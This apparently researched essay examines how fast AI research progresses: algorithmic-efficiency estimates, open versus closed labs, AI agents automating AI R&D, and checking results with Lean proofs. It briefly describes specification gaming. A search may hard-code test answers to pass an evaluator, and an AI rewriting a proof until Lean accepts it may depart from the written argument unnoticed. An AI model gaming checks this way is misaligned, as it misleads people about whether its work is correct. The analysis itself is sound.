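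| Source | What it estimates | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Basic training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Leading models | 6 times | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI, newsletter | All training, author's guess | 10 times | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Catching up, author's forecast | 20 times | 2–200 |

Each row's source measures something different, so the rows don't show that progress in methods has sped up. They are decent evidence that methods improve severalfold each year, but weak evidence for any particular number.

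### Better data and a few large inventions

A tenfold improvement in efficiency each year is hard to reconcile with how little some models seem to have changed. As Epoch AI points out, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods would have to be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar.

Better data probably explains part of the progress. Developers now filter their training text carefully and also train models on text written by other models. In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute, though this required training the larger model first. Lambert, in Interconnects, repeats a saying that machine learning has no new ideas, only new datasets, and calls data research the foundation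 of algorithmic progress.

Some methods also help more as models get larger. Suppose a model's error is proportional to C^(−0.05) with an old method and C^(−0.06) with a new one, where C is compute in units that make the two errors equal when C is 1. To match the old method at compute C, the new one needs only C^(5/6), which is less by a factor of C^(1/6). That factor is 10 when C is a million and 100 when C is a trillion. If a company adopts the new method once and then keeps buying computers, its methods will seem to improve every year.

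In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without particular inventions to measure how much each improved efficiency. Most made training less than twice as efficient. Their benefits also overlapped, so all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement over an older design called the LSTM, compared with the 21.7-fold improvement predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

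The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which reads text one fragment at a time, grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the researchers trained the models to a higher standard. Extending this trend to the compute that developers used in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain. Dividing compute better between model size and amount of text multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else that Gundlach and colleagues included multiplies it by only 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, and on a logarithmic scale 88% of it comes from the transformer and the better division of compute.

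The 3,360-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the 2023 figure assumes about 10^22, more than 100,000 times as much. Small errors in the measured trend become large when extended that far. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, and their study stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

Their result also shows that the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the model it is measured against. If a company trains the same kind of modern transformer every year with more compute, its methods seem to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

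Donoho describes a community that raises its scores through many quick modifications. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, small modifications contributed little to the largest models, and most of the gain came from two inventions. But Google researchers published the first, the transformer, in 2017, and DeepMind researchers published the second, a better way to divide compute between model size and training data, in 2022. Everyone else could then use both, so sharing may still have been essential to the gain.

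### Why these studies can't isolate sharing

Suppose that, without sharing, methods in the first example would have become only twice as efficient. Effective compute would then have grown 10-fold instead of 15-fold. If methods would have become only 1.2 times as efficient, it would have grown 6-fold. The calculation attributes 59% of the actual growth to compute and 41% to methods under either assumption, because it doesn't take into account how much growth would have occurred without sharing.

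Sharing may also have increased spending on computing power. Published evidence that larger models did better probably helped persuade companies to pay for them, although that is an inference. More computing power also lets researchers test more methods, so some of the progress credited to new methods is arguably due to computing power.

A contest on fixed hardware rules out at least the growth of computing power as a cause of progress. In the NanoGPT speedrun, organised by the researcher Keller Jordan, competitors train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each record-holder publishes the code, so the next competitor can start from it. A program by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, set the first time to beat.

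| Date | Record, in minutes |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 |
| June 2024 | 31.4 |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 |
| 17 December 2024 | 3.6 |
| 16 January 2025 | 3.0 |

Nineteen improvements to the original program made training 15 times as fast in under eight months, each cutting the time by about 13% on average. Some of them made better use of the chips without reducing the arithmetic, so algorithmic progress was not quite 15-fold. The pace then dropped sharply, and in July 2025 the record was still about 2.9 minutes. Researchers have since tried AI agents on the same contest.

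The speedrun is a good example of the process Donoho describes, and at least one of its ideas spread much further. Jordan and others developed Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, which set the record of 4 October. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in February 2025 that a modified version needed about half the compute of the usual method. That July it released Kimi K2, which it had trained with a version of Muon. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, while the model in the speedrun has about 124 million.

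But nobody ran the same contest with the code kept secret, so we don't know how much slower progress would have been. Small contests may also miss the most important inventions. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small test, and some methods might even do worse there. Only researchers with a lot of compute would discover how well those methods work.

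### Whether training can keep getting more expensive

Donoho forecast that training costs couldn't rise another hundredfold or thousandfold in the decade to about 2033. He thought data centres already used a noticeable share of the world's energy, and that ageing societies would rather spend their savings on medicine and nursing than on ever-larger models.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, or a hundredfold in a little over three years. Compute for the largest models has grown at close to that rate. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, from March 2023, and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, a 25-fold increase in a little over two years. The cost rises more slowly because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar.

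Sam Altman said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. A hundredfold increase would bring the cost to about $10 billion, which the largest companies could afford. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before. A thousandfold increase, to $100 billion, would be much harder to pay for.

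These comparisons are rough, since most of the capital spending doesn't go to final training runs. Lambert noted in Interconnects that Meta used 16,000 of its 400,000 chips to train Llama 3. Donoho also didn't say which costs he was counting. If he meant a laboratory's annual budget, which he put at hundreds of millions of dollars or soon billions, a hundredfold increase would mean tens or hundreds of billions a year.

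The hundredfold part of his forecast now looks doubtful. He was closer to the truth in expecting smaller gains from plain scaling. Epoch AI wrote in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was a more likely explanation than methods that depend on scale.

Progress still depended on computing power. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in basic training compute would have, but these models use much more computing each time they answer. Some of the computing therefore moved from training models to running them.

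If large inventions help only at scale, a limit on compute would also slow progress in methods. Donoho expects human ideas to become the main source of progress as scaling runs out. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that those ideas may need ever more compute, though their experiments are too small to settle this.

### Whether the closed laboratories keep their lead

Donoho predicted that open research would catch up with the closed laboratories, citing a leaked note in which a Google employee admitted that "we have no moat". He also predicted that other researchers would very soon surpass each laboratory's achievements.

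Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it estimated that they were about three months behind on average. The two studies used different measures, which may explain some of the narrowing. In September 2026 Xiaomi claimed a score of 46 for its best open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Open models had fallen much further behind when that index changed its tasks, so the size of the gap depends partly on the test.

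A steady three-month lag would fulfil only part of Donoho's prediction. Others would match each achievement three months later, but by then the closed laboratories would have something better. If progress sped up, a three-month lag would mean a larger difference in ability.

Fast catch-up doesn't prove that sharing works. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives several reasons why followers might need much less compute than leaders. They may learn the leader's methods, but they can also train on its model's answers, and they know in advance that the goal is achievable. Only learning the leader's methods resembles the exchange Donoho describes.

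Sharing, computing power and new methods may all have played a part in the best-known case of fast AI progress. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, but it hid their full reasoning from users and didn't publish how it trained them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming.

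DeepSeek described its method in a paper. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In an experimental version, this raised the score on a difficult high-school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. It did not release the training data or code, and within about a week Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, had started a public project to recreate them.

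Events after R1's release fit Donoho's account well, because DeepSeek published enough for others to start building on its work at once. How DeepSeek caught up in the first place is less clear. It drew on published research, including its own. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had also trained on answers from OpenAI's models, but outsiders can't tell how much that helped.

DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot AI are also well-funded companies with thousands of chips, not communities of volunteers. If such companies stopped releasing their best models, open-weight models could quickly fall further behind. This is an inference from how few organisations can afford to train a model near the frontier.

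The closed laboratories haven't pulled far ahead of one another. In its December 2025 study, Epoch AI found that the ten best models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at the usual rate. This could be because ideas leak or employees change jobs, but it could also be because all these companies have plenty of computing power and know the same published methods.

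### Whether sharing can be reversed

Donoho called the change to frictionless reproducibility a one-way transition. He argued that researchers will always want to share data and code, and that the technology for it is here to stay. He may well be right on both points, but researchers who want to share and have the technology may still not do it.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about topics such as training data, compute and how their models are used. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Meta, which Donoho had praised for its openness, fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. The 2025 edition used different questions and covered some different companies, so the averages aren't strictly comparable, but they don't support the idea that disclosure always increases.

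As companies disclose less, outsiders will find it harder to tell how much progress comes from better methods and how much from larger training runs. Epoch AI had to base its estimate of how much compute helps on the Llama models because so few model families had enough public data.

The services researchers use to share their work can also change. Papers with Code was a free website that linked machine learning papers to their code and kept leaderboards for thousands of tasks, so it brought Donoho's three practices together. Meta, which owned the site, closed it in July 2025. Hugging Face set up a page of popular papers as a partial replacement.

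Donoho names Hugging Face among the services that the research exchange he describes depends on. TNW reported in September 2026 that Nvidia was buying it for $12.93 billion and had promised to keep it open. The sale doesn't itself reduce sharing, but a company that sells chips to most of the industry will now own one of the main places where researchers exchange their work. If Nvidia ever restricted it, researchers could move to other services, such as CodaLab, a non-commercial platform for contests that Donoho mentions. Moving would still be slow, and they might lose old results.

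R1 and the speedrun show that sharing did not collapse. The evidence fits a split in which a large community keeps sharing while the leading companies disclose less. Donoho was probably right that open research would survive, but the leading companies don't seem to be returning to it.

### Progress while the laboratories published less

The best evidence against the view that openness sets the pace at the frontier is that progress did not slow after the leading laboratories stopped publishing their methods. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave no details of the model's size, training data, compute or training method, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI's index then rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

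This evidence isn't conclusive, because spending on compute grew at the same time and could have made up for less sharing. Progress might have been faster if OpenAI had published everything, though nobody can test that directly.

Defenders of Donoho's view can also reply that closed laboratories still depend on public research. They use the transformer, and many use PyTorch, free model-building software that came from Meta. So secrecy could take years to slow progress, which might happen only once the laboratories had used up the best published ideas.

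The history of reasoning models counts somewhat against this reply. OpenAI built on published work but developed the successful method in private. Epoch AI thinks these models explain much of the speed-up, so the most important recent change in methods may have come from a closed laboratory, with open research mainly helping to spread it afterwards. Donoho's account of how quickly good ideas spread fits this case much better than his account of where progress comes from.

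Another reply is that the laboratories follow the same practices internally. Thousands of employees can presumably rerun each other's experiments, use the same data and compare scores. We know a little about how laboratories use scores. Lambert writes in Interconnects that they treat popular benchmarks as training goals and pay for new data that looks almost identical to the tests. Rivals can also keep competing on public benchmarks after they stop sharing code.

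Outsiders rarely see how employees share work inside these companies, so the idea that they share it freely is mostly an inference. It is plausible, because a company benefits when its researchers build on each other's results. But if sharing among a few thousand people within a company is enough, fast progress requires easy exchange between colleagues, not openness to the world. Donoho's explanation for the speed of AI research would then still hold, but his main reason to expect secretive companies to lose their lead would not.

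## AI systems that carry out AI research

A program can download someone else's code, rerun it and compare scores, just as a researcher can. The practices that Donoho credits with speeding up AI research therefore also supply much of what Good's loop requires: working code to change, data to run it on, and a score that shows whether the change helped. By 2026 AI systems were making many of those changes. It is much harder to say how much this had sped up research as a whole, and most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the systems.

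### Computation on research artifacts

In 2023 Donoho described "computation on research artifacts", in which programs work on the data, code and results that a study leaves behind. For example, if a published study compared five methods on ten datasets, a program could add a sixth method and recompute the whole table. Donoho and Gavish had also proposed that readers should be able to pick one number in a published table and recompute it on random resamples of the data to see how much it varies.

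Donoho describes two operations that a program could use to improve a workflow. A wrapper adds a step before the workflow, to prepare its input, or after it, to process its output. For example, a wrapper could crop photographs around the bird before a program tries to identify it. A tweak varies settings that the original researchers left unexplored and keeps the best combination. Four settings with five possible values each give 625 combinations, which a program can test without help. Donoho thinks much recent machine learning research consists of successful wrappers and tweaks.

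Software had automated parts of AI research for years. Donoho mentions AutoML, tools that build and tune models automatically, and Vizier, a Google service that uses earlier scores to suggest which settings to try next. These systems mostly changed settings that people had listed in advance and scored each version on data kept back from training. People supplied the data, the measure of success and the range of designs to search.

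Once a program has tried all 625 combinations, somebody has to add another setting or a different design, so Donoho expected only "incremental bumps" from automation. He borrowed the statistician Peter Huber's distinction between strategy and tactics, and predicted that people would concentrate on strategy, such as the overall design of a model, and leave the tactics to machines.

That forecast assumes the machine searches through options that people provide. A language model can write code that nobody listed, so it won't necessarily run out of options in the same way.

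### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs. It keeps a collection of candidate programs for the same problem. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, a language model alters some of the better programs, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats. Users normally supply the evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, adds that only correct, high-scoring programs go back into the collection. The system also keeps some variety among them so that the search doesn't narrow to one approach too early.

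Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to computers, which it scored in a simulation of Google's data centres. The rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The company also reported that AlphaEvolve rewrote the part of Gemini's training code that multiplies large tables of numbers. That part ran 23% faster, which cut training time by 1% for Gemini, the language model that AlphaEvolve used.

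The Gemini result is a small but real case of AI speeding up AI training. But if each generation cut training time by another 1%, training speed would double only after about 70 generations. These savings fit Donoho's forecast of incremental gains fairly well, although 0.7% of Google's computers is a large number of machines.

A mathematical result fits his forecast less well. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. People supplied the question and a way to check the answer, but the search did more than work through an idea they had given it.

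Defining the problem for an AI system can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals, because they discovered hidden constraints only when they saw the results. Suppose someone wants a faster program, and the evaluator checks each candidate's answers on the same 100 inputs. The search may find a program that only stores those 100 answers. The user then has to change the evaluator and start again.

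AlphaEvolve's method also spread as Donoho would expect. Google published a description of it, and other developers soon released similar open-source systems. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, and did well with open-weight models. The comparison slightly favors *CodeEvolve*, because the two systems didn't run under the same conditions or with the same budget. It is still decent evidence that a company can't keep a method like this to itself for long by withholding its code.

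### From copying records to setting them

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, June 2025) turned the NanoGPT speedrun into 19 tasks for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out many steps by themselves. In each task, an agent received the previous record-holder's program and had to match the next record. In some versions it also received hints, which ranged from an outline of the next record's code to a description like one in a research paper.

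An agent's score was the share of the human time saving that it recovered. For example, if people had cut the record from 45 minutes to 31.4, an agent that cut the time from 45 minutes to 38.2 would have recovered half. People had supplied the starting program, the target and often the idea, but the agents struggled even with detailed hints.

Agents have become much better at the easier job of rerunning a study when they have its code. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. AI is therefore removing some of the friction that Donoho thought better tools and habits would remove.

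By March 2026, agents were improving training code without a human record to copy. Andrej Karpathy, whose program had set the first time to beat in the speedrun, released a small project called autoresearch. According to Garry's List, it has three files that matter: one that stays fixed, one with the training code, which the agent edits, and one where a person writes plain-English instructions for how the agent should approach the research. The agent changes the code, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes, checks its score, and keeps or discards the change. It can run about 100 experiments a night on one chip.

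Some early reports did not separate improvements made by AI agents from those made by people. Bansal (2026) reported in *Karpathy's Autoresearch* that agents had made 110 code changes in 12 hours, and that the time to train a model as good as GPT-2 on eight chips had fallen from three hours to two in a month. Karpathy attributed most of that fall to a different training dataset, which he had found by trying several. In a later two-day run, the agents tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

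On average, each successful change made training only about half a percent faster. The early human records in the speedrun brought far larger improvements, though people were starting from a program with much more room for improvement. The agents' gains carried over to a model twice as deep as the one they had worked on, so they weren't just due to chance. However, like the speedrun, a five-minute test can miss methods that help only in long runs or large models.

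Karpathy claims the approach applies much more broadly. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that a swarm of agents can work on any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. He wants many agents to explore different ideas in parallel and share what they find, like "a research community" rather than a single student. This is very close to Donoho's research exchange, with agents in place of people. But requiring efficient evaluation excludes a lot, including any method whose value is only clear after a three-month training run.

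### A 52-fold speed-up of one task

Anthropic reports a similar exercise, which it repeats for each new model. It gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

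The slower the starting program, the larger such a number can get. Anthropic warns in a footnote against reading the 52 as a real-world training speed-up, and says it is more informative to compare the models with each other or with the person. That seems right, and by that comparison the models improved enormously in a year. We don't know how far the person would have got in a week.

Even a real 52-fold speed-up of one step may not shorten a whole research project by much. If a project takes 100 hours and 20 of them are spent running training code, running that code 52 times faster would still leave a project of just over 80 hours.

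| Speed-up of the training code | Hours for that step | Hours for the project | Speed-up of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 times | 6.7 | 86.7 | 1.15 times |
| 52 times | 0.4 | 80.4 | 1.24 times |
| Infinite | 0 | 80 | 1.25 times |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a step takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/(1 − p + p/s) times as fast. In the example, speeding up the step 52-fold instead of 3-fold saves just over six more hours out of 100.

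AlphaEvolve made some of the code used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. A 23% speedup reduces that code's running time by about 19%, so the code must have accounted for only about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

The table assumes that researchers do the same experiments as before. If experiments take almost no work to run, researchers may run a hundred instead of five and reach a better answer in the same 80 hours. How much that helps depends on whether the extra experiments can make up for a lack of good ideas and whether there are enough computers to run them.

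### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic publishes a second measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind it, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

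The share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work reached AL5. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. However, the index behind these figures tracks who does the work and does not measure how fast the work goes.

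If the 26% had taken up 26% of everyone's time and Claude reduced that time to zero, research would become 1.35 times as fast by Amdahl's law. The true effect could be smaller, because people still supervise that work, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest. Some of the 26% may also be work that nobody would have done without AI. Anthropic gives the example of 800 fixes to its software in April 2026 that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes are useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work if it would never have assigned a person to make them.

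The steep rise is partly due to where the AL4 threshold falls. If many tasks were just below it in February, a modest improvement could have moved them over it all at once. The company also built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which probably capture coding better than thinking about what to try next. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged two further problems, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge work that AI produced.

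OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate or limit on human help. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with the claim, since an intern also needs direction, but it makes the label less impressive.

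OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whatever it achieves. Before June, the ratio had been below one. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Each researcher was also running more experiments than ever, but the agents can't account for all of that increase because OpenAI's supply of computers had grown too.

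Each company chose what to count, and neither count is easy to convert into a speed of research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence isn't enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. This seems right, since nobody could make a company resume publishing a measure it had dropped because the results had started to look alarming or disappointing.

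### Whether the research got faster

In March 2026, Anthropic asked its researchers how much AI helped them. The median of 130 employees said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Engineers were also merging eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the lines-of-code figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and it expects that the true gain was somewhat below fourfold. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had recommended that the company's staff surveys use larger samples, different framing and finer response options.

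There is good reason to distrust such answers. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 real tasks, in software projects that most of them had worked on for years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

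That trial used tools from early 2025, which are now very old. METR began a follow-up with newer tools later that year and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but the confidence intervals for both estimates included zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers didn't submit tasks they were unwilling to do without AI, and those were likely the tasks where AI helped most. This kind of trial is getting difficult to run because so few people will accept being assigned to work without AI.

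The trials therefore don't show that AI was useless at Anthropic in 2026. They still show a gap of about 40 percentage points between the effect people thought AI had on their working time and the measured effect.

Anthropic judges the overall speedup from AI to be much smaller than its staff do. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace of its research. METR later estimated that the company's models were improving 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. That is compatible with Anthropic's judgement, though it compares the company's pace with its earlier pace, not with the pace it would have without AI.

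A fourfold gain for individuals is compatible with a less than twofold gain for the company. If AI makes people four times as fast at work that used to take two thirds of a project's time, that work now takes a sixth of the original time. If the other third, spent on meetings, decisions and waiting for training runs, doesn't change, the project takes half as long. If those activities took up more than a third of the original time, the gain would be less than twofold.

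Researchers may be waiting for computing power, among other things. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power that went to Astra-class models fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the difference. Anthropic reports having far more new ideas and projects than it has the capacity to pursue. Both observations are consistent with a shortage of computing power for experiments, though a company would try to keep its expensive chips in use even without a shortage.

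The lower estimate also matters for the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on Epoch AI's index added 9% to research productivity, short of the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Their estimate assumes that the fourfold gain reported by staff is accurate. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%. AI could then be making research much faster while remaining far below the level needed for the speed-up to sustain itself. This could still change if the effect per point has risen recently, which neither the survey nor the risk report is precise enough to rule out.

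Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In September 2026 he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as roughly flat. OpenAI's analysis of what its researchers ask agents to do shows success rates generally rising between January and July. But an AI classifier judged those outcomes, OpenAI left out the uncertain ones, and researchers were changing which tasks they delegated. The results Naam cites come from selected tasks, so neither source establishes how much faster OpenAI's research is going.

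### Choosing what to work on

Donoho also forecast that people would keep making the strategic choices. OpenAI says that its people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. The small share is weak evidence by itself, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. But Anthropic also describes large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals, and calls research taste a human advantage for now.

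Anthropic has tested how well AI agents do research when people supply only the problem and the scoring. The problem was how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents proposed and tested their own ideas, shared findings with one another, and closed 97%.

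The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, roughly ten times as long as two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing. Their result didn't transfer cleanly to the company's full-scale models. It is still impressive because the agents designed every experiment themselves, and it goes beyond Donoho's wrappers and tweaks. But automated search works best on problems that come with a score, as this one did.

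In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview's suggested next step beat the human researcher's 64% of the time, as Cunningham and colleagues reported, but Anthropic had chosen the 129 moments tested because the researcher was about to take a wrong turn. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model judged the suggestions, knowing how each session had ended. The rise from 51% to 64% between models released five months apart is good evidence of improvement, but the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the people it works with.

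In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on something closer to ordinary research. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Still, the agents failed at the research rather than the coding, as Donoho and Lambert would expect.

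Anthropic argues that the ability to choose problems well matters less than people think. Inventions like the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI does nearly all of that, each researcher can direct far more work, even if AI never learns to choose problems well.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right that two large inventions produced most of the gain in training efficiency, AI that handled all the smaller improvements between such inventions would speed up the less important part of research. But they didn't study training data, and better data comes partly from the kind of patient trial and error that agents are good at. If data now matters more than new designs, Anthropic's argument is much stronger than it would have been in the transformer's first years.

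## How research results are checked as machines produce more of them

*19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* lists a comment on Donoho's article by Victoria Stodden, who has long worked on making research reproducible, with the subtitle "How to Trust the Robot Researchers: A Pocket Guide". By late 2026 AI systems could write research papers much faster than people could read them, so how results are checked also affects how fast research can go. If people must check each result before anyone builds on it, progress can't get far ahead of the checkers, and any transition stays gradual. That limit disappears if machines can do the checking too.

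### Five ways to check a result

| Check | What it can establish | Main cost | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning shared code | The code and data give the reported numbers | Computing time | Anyone with the files and enough computing power |
| Hidden test set | A system does well on cases its developer hasn't seen | Writing new cases and keeping them secret | The organisers of the test |
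| Outside evaluators | A closed model behaves as reported in their tests | Expert time | People the company lets in |
| Peer review | A few experts found the work sound and worth publishing | Weeks or months of expert time | Specialists in the subject |
| Formal proof | A theorem follows from its definitions and axioms | Turning the argument into code | Anyone can rerun the check, but writing the code takes skill or a capable AI |

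Rerunning code is usually the easiest of these checks, and it establishes the least. It is enough for Donoho's standard, which only requires a paper to record what computers actually did. Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* describes a stronger requirement, that a method should give similar results when somebody else programs it independently. Suppose a new training method beats the old one by two points, but the gain vanishes when another group writes its own version. Rerunning the original code would still show the two-point gain.

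Outside evaluators can study models that other outsiders can't, but readers may not be able to check their findings. For example, Anthropic made cuts to METR's report on Anthropic's unreleased models, so readers have to trust METR, though this is an improvement on having to trust Anthropic.

### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Someone writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean, then a proof that spells out every step. A small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Authors can mark a missing step with the word "sorry" and carry on, so a checker must also confirm that the finished proof contains no "sorry" and adds no axioms.

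Lean's proof checking is much stricter than peer review, since a tired expert can overlook a wrong sign. But Lean can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Suppose someone trying to refute it forgets to specify that the numbers must be positive. Lean will accept 0³ + 1³ = 1³, because that proves the statement in the file. An expert would spot this mistake immediately, but might miss a similar one in hundreds of lines of definitions.

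The check also doesn't cover the article that comes with the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof, so Lean accepted the theorem even though the written proof was still wrong.

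An AI system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it can easily depart from the original argument without anyone noticing, since the test doesn't reward it for preserving that argument. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. People can still compare a particular text with its code, though this takes a lot of work. *Unit* (2026) proposes making the comparison easier by giving each named step in the text its own counterpart in the code, but accepts that such a match wouldn't prove the two arguments are the same.

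Formal proof used to be too slow for most research. The mathematician Thomas Hales and his colleagues took about eleven years, until 2014, to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In October 2026, OpenAI formalised two major results within a day of generating them, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи*. Outside OpenAI, the GitHub user plby posted a Lean proof, in *Erdos90*, of a geometry result that an OpenAI model had found earlier in the year.

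### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each group has one main result, about 156 had a Lean proof and 216 did not.

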